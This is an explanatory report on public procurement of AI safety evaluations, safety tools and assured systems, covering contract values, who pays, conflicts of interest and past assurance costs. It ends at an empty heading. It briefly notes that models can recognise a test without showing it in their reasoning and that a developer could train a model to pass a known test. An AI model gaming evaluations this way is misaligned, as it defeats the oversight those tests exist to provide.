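# How governments pay for AI safety tools, evaluations and assured AI systems

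## What governments buy and how public purchasing works

Public procurement is how government bodies use public money to buy goods and services under published rules. Their spending on AI has grown fast. *Is your government ready to buy AI?*, a post by Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, counts 521 UK public contracts for AI in 2025, worth £1.17 billion, twice the previous year's spending. US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024.

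Some purchases in this field are meant specifically to lower the risk that an AI system fails, is compromised by an attacker or helps someone do harm. They usually cost more than the cheapest product or service that does the same job. The safety premium is the difference in price.

Five public bodies recur among the buyers.

- The General Services Administration (GSA) is the main purchasing agency of the US federal government. It has just issued an AI contracting rule for immediate use in new contracts, ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported.
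- The US Defense Department buys both AI and AI testing through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced contracts with leading US developers, the companies that train AI models.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US Commerce Department, and has bought biological evaluations from at least one outside specialist, SecureBio (2026).
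- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models from inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).
- The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, order corrective action and impose fines, according to the European Commission (2026).

### Three kinds of purchase

Safety tooling is software or equipment bought to reduce the risk of an AI system, such as monitoring, security testing or access controls. University at Buffalo's *UB partnership receives $1.8 million award to accelerate security for AI adoption* reports that AFWERX, the innovation arm of the US Air Force, awarded $1.8 million to HiddenLayer, a firm that sells security for AI. Four Buffalo faculty members joined the work on "AI detection and response", which is software that watches AI models for signs of attack. The money came from a technology-transfer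 programme for small businesses, so the Air Force was paying to develop a tool, not just to license one.

An evaluation service tests an AI model or system for dangerous capabilities, failures or weak safeguards and gives the buyer the findings. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records one such contract, signed with Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July 2025, for research and evaluations to inform decisions about AI security risks. DSIT first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million but signed it for £5 million, which is less than 0.5 per cent of the value of AI contracts UK public bodies awarded that year.

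Governments often buy AI testing tools and testing services through the same purchasing arrangement. The Defense Department has a standing purchase agreement for AI testing, and CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services* lists "Test Technology Tools" and "Testing Services" as separate categories under it. The tools include test harnesses, the software that feeds a system its test cases. The services range from tests of a single algorithm to trials of a whole system in operational use.

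An assured AI system comes with independently checkable evidence that it meets stated safety claims. Few public examples fit this definition fully. The closest is in Chile, where the national digital agency built an internal "sandbox" to test and verify vendors' claims before full deployment, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. The fit is imperfect because the agency produces the evidence itself, when the seller should provide it.

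US Customs and Border Protection bought a biometric recognition system from an outside vendor and found failure rates it could not explain. It could not investigate further because the vendor said its technology was proprietary. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, a 2021 essay by Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts the case and points to one remedy from Amsterdam, where the city drafted standard contract clauses on data quality, transparency and risk management. Such clauses give the buyer a right to evidence, but someone must still produce that evidence and someone else must be able to interpret it.

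### From need to renewal

A US federal purchase starts with the programme office, the team that will use whatever the agency buys. GSA's *Acquisition Planning and Solicitation* shows this office acting first, by defining the outcome it wants and drafting a statement of work. A safety premium is easiest to lose at this point, because it can be left out without anyone having to reject it. If the draft describes a chatbot for benefits queries but doesn't mention testing against malicious prompts, bidders will price a chatbot without that testing, and the agency will score their bids on the same basis.

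Staff may not know that this is the time to raise concerns. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* reports that agency personnel and vendors were often unsure where impact and risk assessments belong in the process set by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook for government contracts. An assessor who arrives after the statement of work is complete can object only by reopening a document that others consider finished.

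The agency then needs funding. The legislature grants an appropriation, which is permission to spend up to a stated sum for a stated purpose, and a certifying official in the agency reserves part of it in writing. The Interior Business Center, a contracting office in the US Interior Department, lists this approval before both the government's own cost estimate and the choice of factors for judging bids. That order can hurt a safer product that costs more. If the official reserved $400,000 because the ordinary version costs that much, and colleagues later decide to give marks for security evidence, a $500,000 bid still fails unless the programme office asks for more money.

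Contracting staff next turn the package into a solicitation, the published requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* explains that US agencies post solicitations on SAM.gov and companies prepare offers in response. A bidder can promise "appropriate safeguards" at no cost, but if the solicitation requires a named test, run by an outsider, with the results handed over, every bidder must include the price of that test. Doty and Sarkesian complained in 2021 that US requirements did not specify adequate standards for AI, and suggested asking for audits of models and disclosure of training data.

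The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has since issued central guidance, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* summarizes it as covering the whole life of a purchase, from risk identification and market research to closeout. AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, an entry in a database of AI law, gives the aim as efficient and competitive buying "at the lowest cost to the taxpayer". Officials could therefore cite the memo either to support a risk requirement or to object to its cost.

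Agencies can also waive the safety requirements that a companion memo sets for "high-impact" AI, broadly systems that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency that does so must track the waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

When bidding, sellers weigh the marks that safety work might earn against the marks that a higher price will lose, and a seller who expects price to dominate leaves the work out. The number of bidders varies widely. UK AISI's £5 million contract drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. When the institute wanted a review of its own methods for assessing risk, it had only one bidder. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records an award of £63,542.92 to SaferAI, a French organisation, with no competition "for technical reasons". A buyer with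 one offer does not know what the cheapest adequate version would have cost, so it cannot measure the premium.

Agency evaluators score the offers, and an authorised official picks the winner. The award method determines how far a better safety score can outweigh a higher price. Losing vendors may protest, and GSA's *Acquisition Award* allows for additional steps when they do, so an official who prefers the more expensive bid has good reason to record why.

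Signing the contract creates an obligation, which legally commits the appropriated money, but the terms can still change. GSA's procedure includes a kickoff meeting with the winner, the programme office and specialists such as security staff, and GSA warns that a contract modification may follow soon after. A manager can use a modification to drop a round of testing if the project is behind schedule, or to add one if something alarming comes up at the kickoff.

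When a contract ends, the programme office and its budget holders can extend the work, reopen the competition or let it lapse. Letting it lapse takes the least effort, because nobody has to argue against safety. In June 2026, DSIT instead gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue specialist security and programme support at UK AISI. DSIT said the work had to continue without a break, and it published the award notice six days after the first notice (DSIT, 2026). Renewal can keep a poor system in place. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises OMB's December 2025 memo on unbiased AI for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

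### Why safer AI costs extra and sells badly

Safety work requires staff and computing time and causes delay, and a seller who skips it avoids all three. Even one type of risk can involve a lot of work. The European Commission's tender *Artificial Intelligence Act* seeks contractors to run risk-modelling workshops, build new tests, write a reporting template and brief officials on new developments. It also provides for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and for uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps a person with a dangerous task. The winning team for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone has three member organisations and three subcontractors, according to FAR.AI Staff (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

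High cost alone would not keep safe AI products off the market, because people pay more for products when they can tell they are better. With AI, they often cannot tell. Open Contracting Partnership found that many agencies buy off-the-shelf AI tools without the expertise to vet vendors' claims. Even at the Defense Department, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) identifies a lack of maturity and domain knowledge among the department's own AI testers as a key problem. Hickok objects that the December 2025 memo lets vendors evaluate themselves, which leaves buyers relying on vendors' claims.

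When an agency cannot tell which AI systems have been thoroughly tested, sellers can stop testing even though it is worth more than it costs. Suppose testing adds $200,000 to a seller's costs and is worth $300,000 to an agency. If the agency could recognise a tested system, it would pay for the testing and both sides would gain. If it cannot, and believes that half the sellers who claim to have tested really did, the claim is worth only $150,000 to it, which is less than the testing costs. Honest sellers then lose money and stop testing. As they do, the agency trusts the claim less and offers less for it, and the premium falls towards zero.

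Independent evidence is the obvious solution and the reason to want assured systems, but the difficulty then becomes choosing who does the checking. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the AI Office was still collecting experts' views on how independent and how qualified an outside evaluator of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

Even with better information, agencies and developers would still underinvest in AI safety, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the contract. Suppose a test that shows whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon costs $1 million, saves the buying agency $100,000 in expected losses and saves everyone else $5 million. The test is worth paying for if the benefits to everyone are counted, but not for an agency that considers only its own budget, or for a developer whose customers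 all reason like that agency.

### User, regulator and early customer

How much of that outside benefit a public buyer ought to count depends on the capacity in which it is buying.

As a user of AI, a government buys safety tools to protect its own operations. The Air Force, for example, is interested in detecting attacks on its models. Much like a bank or hospital, an agency can justify paying extra if doing so prevents larger losses to itself. Open Contracting Partnership warns that failed AI projects can cost governments millions, so a user may recover some of the premium by avoiding such failures. A large user can also spread the cost. CDAO's testing programme supplies common tools across the Defense Department, focusing initially on software that classifies images and detects objects in them. This role is the easiest to defend to an auditor, but it is also the narrowest, because harm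 to outsiders counts only when the agency would have to answer for it.

As a regulator, the Commission buys evidence, and its tender rests on three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets the Commission request fixes or restrict a model's availability. The tender is worth €9.08 million across six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one type of risk, and the sixth provides software for running tests on AI agents. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It therefore has some capacity of its own but buys in specialist help.

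For such a buyer, a cheaper test "does the same job" only if its findings are strong enough to support an order against a large company. If the developer has already seen the test, it could have trained its model to pass, so the tender asks for tools that stay private to the Commission. UK AISI and CAISI also buy evidence, but they do not have the AI Office's power to fine. Their case for paying more depends on whether ministers, officials and developers act on what they learn.

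An early customer pays extra so that suppliers exist for later buyers. CDAO claims this role for its testing agreement, which is open to all federal agencies and, it says, "propels market growth". CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, set up the agreement with 79 firms, 44 of them small businesses, each with a ceiling of up to $15 million. The ceiling limits what agencies may order but does not oblige them to order anything, so a firm deciding whether to hire ten testers would want to see orders.

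Short contracts raise the same doubt, because it is hard to build a business on a few months of work. An outside administrator managed UK AISI's evaluation fund under a £2.3 million contract that ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, according to DSIT (2025). Repeat buyers help more. SecureBio's share of the European work is its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after the one from CAISI.

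An agency that pays a premium as an early customer is betting that others will buy later. The bet can be a good one even when the product is a poor bargain for that agency, but the premium comes out of its own budget. Congress gives a benefits office money to pay benefits, so a contracting officer there who pays 30 per cent above the going rate to create a testing industry will struggle to explain which line of the appropriation covers the premium.

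## Evaluation services: what they cost and who pays

A benefits office can run a chatbot without testing it, so the full price of any test it buys is part of its safety premium. A regulator has to do some testing, so its premium is only the extra it pays for stronger evidence. Both need to know what a good test costs, but public contract records usually give only a total.

### What goes into the price

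An evaluation starts with threat modelling, in which specialists work out who might misuse a model, or how it might cause harm without being misused, and which step towards that harm it would make easier. This work needs very little computing, but the specialists' time is expensive. DSIT (2026) hired RAND Europe, a research institute, for £348,959 over six months (about £58,000 a month) to develop ways of identifying and monitoring risks as advanced AI spreads into critical national infrastructure.

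Test designers then turn the threat into tasks with a scoring rule. Reusing an existing test is cheaper than writing a new one. SecureBio will do both for the European Commission, reusing its Virology Capabilities Test and writing new tests for biological threats that existing ones miss. New tests take more expert labour because one person must write each question, another must check the answer, and engineers must build the software that puts the questions to the model.

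A score means little without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. If a model gets 40 per cent on a virology test, the buyer needs to know whether a working virologist would get 20 or 80 per cent. If the test takes eight hours and the evaluator pays 25 virologists £100 an hour, the fees come to £20,000, plus the cost of recruiting them.

Uplift studies cost more because they compare people who have the AI model with people who don't, and the groups must be large enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose 20 per cent of unaided people complete a task and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 40 per cent. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect), the study needs about 80 people in each group. If each person works 16 hours at £30 an hour, wages come to about £77,000.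 Detecting a rise to only 30 per cent takes about 290 people in each group, which raises wages to about £278,000. A buyer who cuts the budget for such a study may get a finding of "no significant uplift" only because the study was too small to detect it.

Computing used to be a minor part of the cost of an evaluation, but for the hardest tests it can now exceed everything else. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, reported in September 2026 that one model's attempts at its set of Erdős problems, open mathematical questions posed by Paul Erdős, used over $220,000 of computing. The computing cost of a safety test in which a model works alone for hours would likewise be the number of tasks, times the attempts at each, times the cost of an attempt, so doubling the attempts to get a steadier score would double the bill. Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025) found that the cost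 of running benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, has been growing from year to year.

Some evaluations also need secure facilities. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may produce text that nobody should be able to copy, so the evaluator needs restricted computers and vetted staff. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside testers need "white-box" access, meaning a view of a model's internal workings, because models can recognise a test without showing it in their written reasoning. A developer would also want strong security around anyone with that access.

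The evaluator must then repeat much of the work for each new model. Suppose a test costs $600,000 to design and baseline, and $100,000 to run. Testing one model costs $700,000, while testing ten costs $1.6 million, or $160,000 each. A government that tests every leading model therefore gets far better value from a test than an agency that checks only one product. But tests stop being useful when the questions leak or models start answering nearly all of them correctly. If that happens after only three models, the cost is $300,000 each.

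Evaluators can save money by running cheap tests on every model and keeping expensive ones for models that show a worrying ability. But a cheap test may miss the model for which the expensive one mattered most. The AI Office is studying this trade-off. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes research, co-written by the office, on how evaluations can give useful information about risk without overburdening developers.

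### The European Commission's tender

The Commission's tender for help with AI safety covers nearly all of these costs in one purchase. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due on 25 August 2025 (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The published totals differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute gave a figure of €9.08 million before bidding opened, while a tender-listing site gives an estimated value of €9.33 million for the Commission's notice of 10 July 2025.

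The five risk lots cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks, which Werner describes as including social disruption and the erosion of democratic processes. For each lot, the workshops with the AI Office must produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and the contractor fits both existing public tests and the private ones it builds into that framework. The European Commission also wants a standard procedure for turning test results into a risk assessment, so that its staff can repeat the process after the contractor leaves. The sixth lot, for testing agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), includes software, cloud support and a testing method.

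The CBRN lot went to FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* names three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

For the loss-of-control lot, the Commission hired Equistamp, Epoch AI and METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, according to The Irish Times' *You should freak out* (2026), which drew on EU procurement records. The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy whose partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The contract runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis's *AI safety project work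 the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it knows the rules well but may be slow to find fault with them.

None of these winners' announcements includes a price. If the Commission divided the €9.08 million equally, each lot would get about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for three years. The CBRN team would have to support six organisations on that. A single computing bill like Epoch AI's would take more than a third of a lot's annual budget. The tender can pay for a good deal of threat modelling and test design, but not for many runs of the most expensive tests unless somebody else covers the computing.

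Someone other than the government often pays for evaluation services. METR describes its contract with the AI Office as a small part of its income, most of which comes from donors. It also uses "significant free tokens", units of AI model use that customers normally pay for. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant for general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, roughly twice the value of the whole EU tender. The same donor gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, which would more than cover two runs on the scale of the Erdős test. Governments are therefore buying from organisations whose staff, methods and equipment donors have largely paid for, so contract prices understate the cost of building the same capacity from nothing.

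The market is also small. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, advertised a webinar where AI safety groups could find partners for a bid, one week before the deadline. Several buyers use the same suppliers. SecureBio works for both CAISI and the Commission, and SaferAI reviewed UK AISI's risk methods before joining the CBRN team. Equistamp works on two EU lots. Sharing suppliers saves money because the same test doesn't have to be developed twice, but a mistake in one group's method could mislead regulators in both the US and Europe.

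### The UK's contracts

UK AISI has bought evaluations in smaller pieces and at very different prices. One of the earliest contracts, for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice, cost £293,151 for twelve weeks from 1 February 2024, or about £24,000 a week (Contracts Finder, 2024, a UK government website for public contracts). DSIT awarded it directly. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts, has the same description of the work and states that only one supplier could provide it.

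Later that year the institute wanted far more tests than its staff could write, and DSIT hired a small firm, Smarter Society, to administer its evaluation fund. The contract was worth £2.3 million over five months, or about £100,000 a week. DSIT's notice does not separate the firm's fee from any money it passed on to evaluators, so readers cannot judge whether the price was good. A fee of 10 per cent would have left £2.07 million for tests, while a fee of 30 per cent would have left £1.61 million. DSIT published the award on 9 October 2025, more than six months after the contract had ended and too late to help anyone price a bid for the institute's next big purchase.

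That purchase was the £5 million cyber and autonomy contract with Rethink Priorities UK. DSIT gave 70 per cent of the marks for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value, so a bidder could include expensive experts and still be competitive. The award notice has no end date, so the contract's weekly cost cannot be compared with that of the earlier contracts.

Together with the RAND Europe contract and SaferAI's small review, these purchases come to about £8 million, close to the value of the EU tender. The British approach is more flexible because the institute can move money to a new risk within months, while the Commission chose its risk categories in 2025 and will pay for work on them until the end of 2028. But the British approach also requires repeated bidding, and the short jobs discourage contractors from investing.

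### Who pays, and what the payer controls

A government can get a model tested in four main ways, and only the first two put most of the bill on the taxpayer.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who sees the results | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | The government body | The government body, which decides what to publish | The state may also want AI investment |
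| Bought services | The buyer, in the contract | The buyer, and others if the contract allows | The contractor wants the next contract |
| Free access under a voluntary agreement | The government and the developer, by negotiation | Usually both | The tester needs to keep its access |
| Audits paid for by developers | The developer, unless a law or regulator fixes it | The developer first, then anyone the rules name | The auditor wants to keep its client |

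Governments need in-house staff to write contracts and recognise weak answers, but these staff are hard to recruit. Most of the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. National regulators are worse off. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing experts to better-paying technology companies, the Future of Life Institute reported. He added that even richer countries may hesitate to enforce the law against AI companies they are investing in. Officials on a fixed salary don't depend on clients, but they may still face pressure from ministers who want to announce a new factory or data centre.

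A government that buys an evaluation service gets skills it could not hire and puts some distance between the minister and the finding. The contractor's interest in being hired again can bias its findings in either direction, because a regulator that wants grounds for action may reward alarming results, while a department that wants a quiet launch may reward reassuring ones. Many contractors also have ties to the companies they test. The Irish Times notes that METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but an evaluator that relies on free tokens from AI companies would still have a problem if the companies stopped providing them.

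CAISI relies heavily on free access to models, which five developers provide under voluntary agreements. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Both developers agreed to provide access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. CAISI pays for its own staff and any outside help from a limited budget. This arrangement costs taxpayers little and gives officials access while developers can still fix faults. But a developer that dislikes the findings can offer less access next time, and officials know this when they decide how hard to press the developer and how much to publish.

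Access can be slow to arrange. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is now testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that one of the two companies had spent months negotiating access. A tester who waits three months for a model that its developer will replace in six loses half the time in which the findings could be useful. The depth of access also matters. Apollo Research warns that governments with the same access as ordinary customers may soon be unable to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control.

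Developer-paid audits have advanced the most in 2026. Illinois Senate Bill 315 takes a statutory approach, which lets legislators define what an audit must cover. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. No court can enforce the Accord, so a company could in principle appoint a lenient auditor, agree a narrow scope and still claim to have complied.

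Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and can watch a model during training, whereas an ordinary auditor sees only the finished product. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to accepting them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Because they work on site, embedded evaluators can ask for a missing log file the same afternoon. But they also spend their days with the people whose work they review, and they depend on the company for a desk, a login and permission to speak. Bank supervisors who work inside large banks face the same difficulty, and regulators can rotate them so that they don't grow too close to bank staff. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its evaluators could let someone else choose them, and could give up the right to dismiss them or withhold their reports.

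### Should developers pay for everything?

The case for charging developers the whole cost is strong. They create the risk and earn the revenue, and a company that has to pay for tests has a reason to build models that are easier to test. They can also afford it. A $220,000 computing bill, which would take up a large part of an EU contractor's budget for a year's work, is a minor expense for a company that trains leading models. EU law already puts some of this cost on developers by requiring those with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks themselves. The Commission's €9.08 million pays for checking and adding to that work.

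A common argument is that whoever pays for an evaluation shapes its findings. METR's *Why donate?* makes a version of this argument, presenting independent funding as part of how METR keeps its research accurate. That is a fundraising page, and there is better evidence from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

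The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the money. But it suggests that the plants' power to choose and reward their auditors had been making audits worse. A government can take that power away from AI developers and still make them pay for evaluations. It could charge each large developer a levy, pool the money, and let a public body choose the evaluators, set the scope and decide what to publish. A levy of $1 million a year on each of ten developers would raise $30 million over three years, well over twice the value of the EU tender.

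A levy would still leave some costs with the taxpayer. A developer abroad may refuse to pay, and a company that releases a model for anyone to download may have closed by the time somebody finds a dangerous use for it. There is no obvious company to charge for threat modelling of a risk that no current model poses. Public bodies also need enough of their own staff to tell when an evaluator's work is poor. If the levy pays those salaries too, the regulator's budget depends on how well the companies it regulates are doing.

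The strongest objection to making developers pay therefore applies to audits in which they also choose the auditor. The Accord and the embedded-evaluator pledges are voluntary, and a company can withdraw from either when a finding threatens a launch. Until a law prevents this, a government that relies only on developer-paid audits saves a few million a year on tests but loses its best way to check whether the audits are any good.

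## Safety tools and assured systems: where the extra cost comes from

A safety tool or an assured system must keep working after delivery, whereas an evaluation ends with a report. The supplier of a tool or system must therefore build it, show that it works, and show that again whenever the product changes. The agency also has costs beyond the price.

The staff time needed to use a safety tool can cost more than the licence. Suppose a benefits office runs monitoring software on a chatbot that handles 50,000 conversations a day, and the software flags 1 per cent of them. If each flag takes three minutes to review, the office needs 25 hours of staff time a day, or just over three full-time people. The office could halve that work by setting the software to flag half as many conversations, but the software would then probably miss more real attacks.

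### How a supplier assures a system

To assure a system, a supplier first writes down what it claims. Each claim should be specific enough for an outsider to try to disprove, such as "a user can't open anyone else's benefits file" rather than "the chatbot is safe". Writing claims takes mostly staff time, and it can expose faults before anyone writes code. The engineers on LOCK, a secure computer that Honeywell began building for the US government in 1987, started by defining precisely what the government's security standard meant. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) reports that they found ambiguities that could have led to security flaws.

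The supplier then produces evidence for each claim. Tests show how the system behaved in the cases someone tried. Analysis can cover cases nobody has run, for example by tracing every route through which the software could reach a file. A mathematical proof shows that a precise description of the software can't break a precisely stated rule, whatever the input. Proofs need scarce specialists and cover only the rules that someone wrote down.

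Someone other than the supplier has to check the evidence. The supplier can budget for the checker's fee more easily than for the extra work the checker may demand. The LOCK project aimed for A1, the highest grade in the government's standard. Secure Computing, which took the project over from Honeywell, never put LOCK through the full A1 evaluation, partly because the evaluators might have required revisions that the struggling young firm couldn't afford. Instead, it gave its assurance documents directly to customers, who used them when deciding whether to trust the product with classified information.

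When the supplier changes the product, some of the evidence no longer applies, and the supplier has to find out which parts and redo them. The total cost therefore includes a one-off cost for claims, tools and the first round of evidence, plus a cost for every new version. If F is the one-off cost, R the cost of re-assuring one version, v the number of new versions and n the number of buyers, each buyer pays (F + vR) / n, plus whatever it spends on its own checks.

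Suppose the one-time work costs $1.5 million, the work repeated for each version costs $200,000, and the supplier releases four versions a year for three years. The total is $3.9 million, of which $2.4 million is repeat work. A single buyer would pay the full $3.9 million, while ten buyers splitting it equally would pay $390,000 each. At eight versions a year, the total rises to $6.3 million. A buyer that insists on its own special version has no one to share that version's costs with.

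### What assurance has cost

Few projects have published what assurance added to their costs. LOCK was a machine meant to hold secret and unclassified data together without leaking the secrets, a feature called multi-level security. Its development from 1987 to 1992 cost about $23 million. Because the work was under a government contract, staff had to log their hours against more than 300 tasks.

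Smith sorted the hours and found that formal assurance, which meant writing mathematical specifications, proving things about them and matching them to the code, added 58 per cent to the labour on the security-critical software. Together with separate checks on the encryption software, it raised total software labour by 26 per cent, from about 167,000 hours to 211,000. The overall increase is smaller because much of the system, including its version of Unix, was outside the security-critical part and needed no proof. Neither figure includes hardware, programme management or the A1 evaluation, which never took place. Smith thinks 58 per cent may be slightly high as a ratio, because it ignores shared design and testing work, but too low as an estimate of what reaching A1 would take.

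Formal methods took 47 per cent of the assurance hours and found 68 per cent of the flaws that the team detected in LOCK's multi-level security. Ordinary integration and testing took 34 per cent of the hours and found 11 per cent. These figures overstate the advantage of formal methods, because the LOCK team did relatively little testing, and more thorough tests later found many flaws in the same mechanisms.

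The results were different once the company turned LOCK into a product, the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between secret and unclassified networks. This work cost about $9 million more over two years. During one 90-day period, the guard's developers, testers and assurance staff found about 205 flaws, of which only 24, or 12 per cent, concerned multi-level security. LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use, and about half of the development effort on the guard went into reliability and performance.

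At first, the proofs didn't cover the guard's main job. A mail guard has to carry messages across the boundary that LOCK was built to enforce, so LOCK's engineers exempted the mail software from the proofs. They later extended the specification to cover what the guard did. Until then, a buyer could have paid for a sound proof that didn't show whether the guard leaked.

Proving that software is correct takes less work than it used to. seL4 is the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including new research, tools and proof libraries. It estimates that repeating the job would take less than 10, so a similar project could avoid about 15 person-years of one-off work.

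*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a blog post from the seL4 team (microkerneldude, 2016), reports that design, coding and proof cost less than $400 per line, excluding one-off tools and libraries. A similar kernel without the proof had cost between a third and half as much. On those figures, the safety premium for all of seL4 would be roughly $1.7 million to $2.3 million. These are the developers' own estimates for work in a university, and a company might well charge more.

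Trustworthy Systems compares the cost of seL4 with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. At that rate, seL4 would cost $8.7 million, and the group argues that the buyer would get less assurance for the money. The rule of thumb is much weaker evidence than LOCK's logged hours, and the group has an interest in making proof look cheap.

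A buyer can't scale these figures in proportion to a system's size, because verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification (Heiser 2026). A specification twice as long takes four times the work. Splitting a system into four equal modules could in theory cut the effort to a quarter, but Heiser calls this highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. Suppliers who want an affordable proof therefore keep the critical part small and design it so that faults elsewhere can't invalidate what has been proved.

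### FedRAMP: one approval for many agencies

Most agencies rent cloud services instead of buying proved software. For those services, they rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB set up in 2011 and GSA runs. FedRAMP lets many agencies reuse one assessment of a service's security.

Under the traditional route, the provider documents its security controls, fixes the gaps and hires an independent assessor to test the controls. An agency that wants the service sponsors it by reviewing the assessor's report, questioning the provider and authorising the service. Other agencies can then use the same file when they make their own decisions, which GSA calls "do once, use many times".

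*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gathered cost estimates for approvals between 2020 and 2022. Eight providers' estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, partly because they counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered its staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Most sponsoring agencies' estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000, mainly for staff to review documents and deal with the provider. Two agencies also included the cost of authorising their own systems that used the service.

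The provider pays its share up front and has to recover it through its prices. The sponsor pays out of its own budget for a review that also benefits every later agency, so each agency has a reason to wait for another to go first. Providers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find, and agencies said they lacked the money and staff to sponsor a provider.

Sharing approvals lowers the cost per agency. In April 2023 FedRAMP had 300 approved services, and the 24 largest agencies had used those approvals 1,478 times, or about five times per service. Spread over five agencies, the eight providers' average cost of $1.55 million would come to about $310,000 each. The cost per agency would be much lower for a popular service and much higher for a specialised one with a single customer.

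Approval also brings recurring costs. New FedRAMP rules require providers to report every quarter on incidents, accepted vulnerabilities and major changes, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Providers may also have to pay to switch schemes, because FedRAMP will stop accepting new approvals under its older route in June 2027 and guarantees existing ones only until the end of 2028.

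A FedRAMP approval concerns security, such as whether someone could steal, alter or block access to an agency's data. A language model inside an approved service could still give wrong answers or help with a dangerous request.

### What suppliers can assure around a language model

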